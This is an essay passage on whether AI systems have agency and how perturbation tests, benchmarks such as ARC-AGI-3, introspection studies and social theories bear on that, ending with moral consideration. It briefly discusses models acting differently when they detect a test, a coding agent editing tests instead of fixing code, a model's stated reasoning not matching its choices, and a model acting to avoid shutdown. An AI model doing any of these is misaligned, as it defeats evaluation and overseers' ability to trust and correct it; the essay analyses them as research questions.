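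Hallgren notes that cognitive scientists disagree about whether language models have genuine memory or merely keep a window of recent text. This may matter less for agency than what the model can do with the text. Suppose an agent's "save" command starts deleting files. If the agent detects that a file has disappeared and switches to another command, it has adjusted to a change in the effects of its actions. It may retain nothing of this in its next conversation, but the adult with amnesia also forgets her corrected sums, and she still looks like an agent while she is correcting them.

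Kagan and colleagues' test is whether a system's rule itself changes. The result is unclear here because the earlier text of a conversation, like a learning program's adjustable numbers, can count either as memory or as part of the rule. The agent switches commands either way.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this kind of adjustment by putting systems into unfamiliar environments, where they have to work out what to do by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's July post *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

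The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects the model to the environment and controls, among other things, what the model sees of its earlier moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favor any company's models, so it gives the fairer comparison with the earlier scores. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works from. The model was the same, so the gap suggests that how well a system adapts can depend heavily on what it keeps from its past. The choice of boundary therefore also matters, since the model adapts much better with one harness than with the other.

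These scores show that systems built on language models can act in situations unlike those in their training data. But they don't support the idea that learning preserves agency by making a system's future behavior hard to predict, because a system that has worked out an environment is probably easier to predict than one that is still trying actions to see what happens.

Some AI systems may model their predictors. Developers report that some recognize when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable as a guide to behavior elsewhere. But a program that changed its output whenever it found the word "test" would only be a variant of Ismael's box, so judging agency depends on whether the change helps the system reach some goal.

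### Changing the circumstances

Samengo observes that goal-directed agents can usually get around obstacles, so a perturbation test of a coding agent could put obstacles in its way. We might ask it to fix a failing program, then rename a file, take away its search tool or add a second bug. It would pass to the extent that it changed its actions and still got the program working.

The same method can separate goals that usually lead to the same actions. An agent whose goal is a working program and one whose goal is passing tests will both repair most bugs. If we let the agent edit the tests, the second one has an easier option, which is to change the tests instead of fixing the program. An observer who could predict every edit in the original situation might not know which goal the agent had until someone made this change.

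An agent should also keep pursuing its goal when something irrelevant changes. The misleading statement in Zeng and colleagues' experiment didn't affect the right answer, yet it changed two strong models' answers from 623 to 622. This is evidence against the models steadily pursuing the right answer in that case. However, one arithmetic problem provides little evidence about their behavior in general, and people fall for misleading remarks too.

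Changing a scenario can reveal a goal that an AI system's explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle it would have driven on again, whereas a goal of saving the women fits both choices. Two choices can't establish a stable goal, but they do cast doubt on the explanation.

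*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. According to the paper, earlier tests mixed up goal-directedness with ability. Suppose a model's results on the separate steps of a job imply that it could finish 80 jobs out of 100. If it finishes 60 when given whole jobs, it has used three quarters of its ability. A weaker model that could finish only 20 jobs, and finished all 20, would get a higher score.

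This separates trying from succeeding, which MEG doesn't do. A fully predictable model could also get the highest score. But a model may fall short for reasons other than not trying. It may lack the ability to keep track of a long job, even if it can do every step.

The same work mentions psychological tests that treat persistence as a sign of goal-directedness in people. Persistence is a doubtful sign in an AI agent, since Wooldridge's wasp persisted for forty rounds. A coding agent that runs the same command ten times in a row, getting an error each time, could be stuck as the wasp was, but there are other possibilities.

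Hydari and Iqbal's formula shows how an exact loop can arise. If the decoder always takes the most probable token and the failed step adds nothing to the input *S*, every later output *Y* must be the same. This could happen if the surrounding program discarded the error message. The fault would then lie in the model's input, and passing on the message might fix it. Raising the temperature might also break the loop, but only by chance.

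The repetition may come from the program surrounding the model, which Hydari and Iqbal say can retry automatically. Retrying is also sensible if the error has a temporary cause, such as a busy server. To find out whether an agent is stuck, we could change the error message to say that the command no longer exists. An agent that kept running the command for another ten rounds would look very much like the wasp, but one that searched for a replacement would not, even if we had predicted the search.

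The best current systems probably get out of such loops usually, at least in environments like ARC-AGI-3, because a system that kept repeating failed moves could hardly score well there. A system with a high average score could still get stuck occasionally, and the score is weaker evidence about jobs that last for days.

### Looking inside, and looking at society

Kagan and colleagues argue that we can't tell from behavior alone whether a system is an agent, and that if we try, we risk mistaking mimicry for agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so a system's results may not reflect its abilities. Different mechanisms can also produce similar results. For example, a program that seeks rewards may do as well as one that tries to keep as many options open as possible.

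Perturbation tests partly address this worry, since we can deal the poker player better cards. But nobody can test every circumstance, and examining a system's internals may show what it would do in the untested ones.

Research on introspection shows how hard it can be to tell from the outside which mechanism produced a behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey altered the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models by adding a pattern that represented a concept. The models could detect this with some accuracy, but they might only have noticed that something was unusual, without recognizing that the disturbance was internal. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without tampering with its internal activity. Four models with publicly available weights often reported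 tampering in these trials too.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system introspects. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and calls for evidence about the mechanism. Establishing agency probably requires such evidence too. But internal evidence has to be combined with evidence from behavior, because a pattern inside a network represents a goal only if changing it changes what the system tries to bring about.

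Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think this search is a mistake. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, in social life, rather than a property inside an individual that researchers could locate or measure. The status goes together with being accountable. Some languages mark it in their grammar. In Samoan, for example, the form of a sentence can indicate whether the speaker sees someone as an active participant. In one study they cite, people who shared a language and a culture differed in whether they treated a chatbot as an agent.

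They also worry that if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for harm the company caused. This is a good reason to be careful about who is held responsible for what an AI system does, but a court can hold the company responsible even if the system adapts as flexibly as a person.

The practical concern less clearly supports the claim about agency. How people classify a coding agent doesn't affect whether it finds a renamed file, and a society that refused to call it an agent would still have to plan for what it might do. The tests seem able to detect agency in the sense of a capacity to act towards goals and adjust, though agency in the sense of a standing to be held accountable may well depend on social practice.

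The social view also differs from the view that agency depends on an observer's ignorance. A judge who learns to predict someone's behavior still holds him responsible. Likewise, if accountability makes something an agent, a machine doesn't lose its agency just because an engineer discovers how it works.

### Surprise and the next word

People can wrongly infer that an AI system has agency because its behavior surprises them. A chatbot's unexpected reply may come from a high sampling temperature, a rounding difference on a busy server or an odd sentence in the prompt. None of these is a reason to think the chatbot was pursuing a goal. If the reply does seem to serve a goal, a sensible test is to change the situation and see whether later replies still serve it.

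Knowing how a system works is not a reason to deny that it has agency. People often say that a language model "only predicts the next word". This is roughly true of how it produces text, but it leaves out which words the model picks and why. A chess player built in the Game of Life only follows a rule about neighboring cells, yet it still finds good moves. Similarly, a coding agent picks one token at a time, but it may still pick whichever tokens lead to a working program.

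Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that most current AI systems are "essentially token-prediction machines", but they don't think this settles whether those systems are agents. They describe a profile of seven capacities rather than a single test: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and none requires the system to be made of any particular parts. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both rank low on this profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

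An AI agent can exercise some agency even when people set its goals. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of these goals, as a passenger does for a driverless taxi, and that the system chooses only the steps towards them. But a human taxi driver also goes where the passenger asks. He has more agency than the car because he has other goals, such as earning a living. Still, he uses some of that agency to find a way around a blocked road, which the car can also do.

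Learning how a system works sometimes shows that it had no agency. A chatbot may seem to be planning a trip with us until we learn that it prints the same ten messages to everyone. This shows a lack of agency because the messages wouldn't change if we missed our flight. Learning that a system predicts tokens doesn't show that its messages are fixed in this way.

A language model that continues a story about a burglar may write out the burglar's plan in detail without planning a burglary, because describing someone's pursuit of a goal isn't the same as pursuing it. If the text could open real doors, we would need to find out whether the system kept looking for a way in after finding one locked.

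### What we might owe an AI system

If agency is one of the things that earn a being moral consideration, it matters a great deal whether agency depends on the observer. The argument against letting it depend on ignorance goes roughly like this:

1. What we owe a being can't shrink merely because we have learned to predict it.
2. If agency depended on the observer's ignorance, learning to predict a being could remove its agency.
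3. So agency of that kind can't be what we owe a being consideration for.

Suppose a neurologist can predict everything a patient will do, but a nurse can't. If the patient's moral claims depended on observer-relative agency, only the neurologist could ignore her pleas. Almost nobody would accept this. The neurologist might even have greater duties to the patient, because he would know better than the nurse what would hurt the patient.

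The argument shows only that being able to predict an AI system is a bad reason to deny that it has moral claims. A developer who can reproduce every run of a model doesn't learn from this whether the model deserves moral consideration. The argument leaves open whether AI systems have moral claims, and even whether agency gives anything such claims.

Someone who takes a relational view might reply that moral standing comes from a being's relationships and its place in a community, not from any inner properties. Timaite and Castelle discuss accountability, not what we owe to machines, but one could extend their view this way. We do owe more to our own children than to strangers because of our relationship with them.

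The relational reply may be right about children, but that wouldn't make ignorance relevant, because a mother who knows her son's habits perfectly is still his mother. The reply has more trouble with communities whose practices are wrong. Roman law gave slaves the standing of tools, and we want to say that the Romans owed them more than the law recognized. The natural explanation is that slaves had aims and could suffer, whatever anyone's practices were. A relational theorist could answer that the Romans should have adopted better practices, which were possible, but would probably have to mention the slaves' aims and suffering to explain why those practices were better.

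Some current work on AI welfare treats agency as a possible reason to give AI systems moral consideration, either alongside consciousness or on its own. The reasoning is that things can go well or badly for a system that has its own goals. Others think nothing can go badly for a being that feels nothing, so agency would matter only as a sign of consciousness or in combination with it.

Either way, the agency in question has to be richer than a thermostat's, or we would have moral obligations to thermostats. Chai and Railton's account of more sophisticated agency includes memory of past episodes, self-reflection, emotion and behavior governed by norms. It isn't obvious which of these would matter morally. Kagan and colleagues say that using the same terms for two systems with the same informational properties doesn't make them morally equivalent, and that moral status may depend on which properties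 a system has and how many.

Asking the system is unlikely to settle much. Blandfort and Pawar's results concern behavior, not feelings, but they suggest that a model's statements about itself mostly reflect what it has learned about AI assistants in general. A model's statement that it does or doesn't mind being shut down is therefore weak evidence about that particular model. We would learn more if it took extra steps to avoid being shut down, across many situations and with nothing in its instructions to suggest doing so, though this would be evidence of a goal, not of a feeling.

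A high temperature setting, which makes a chatbot's outputs more random, would be no evidence of agency. If a company raised the temperature, users would find the chatbot less predictable, but it is hard to see why they would owe it anything more.
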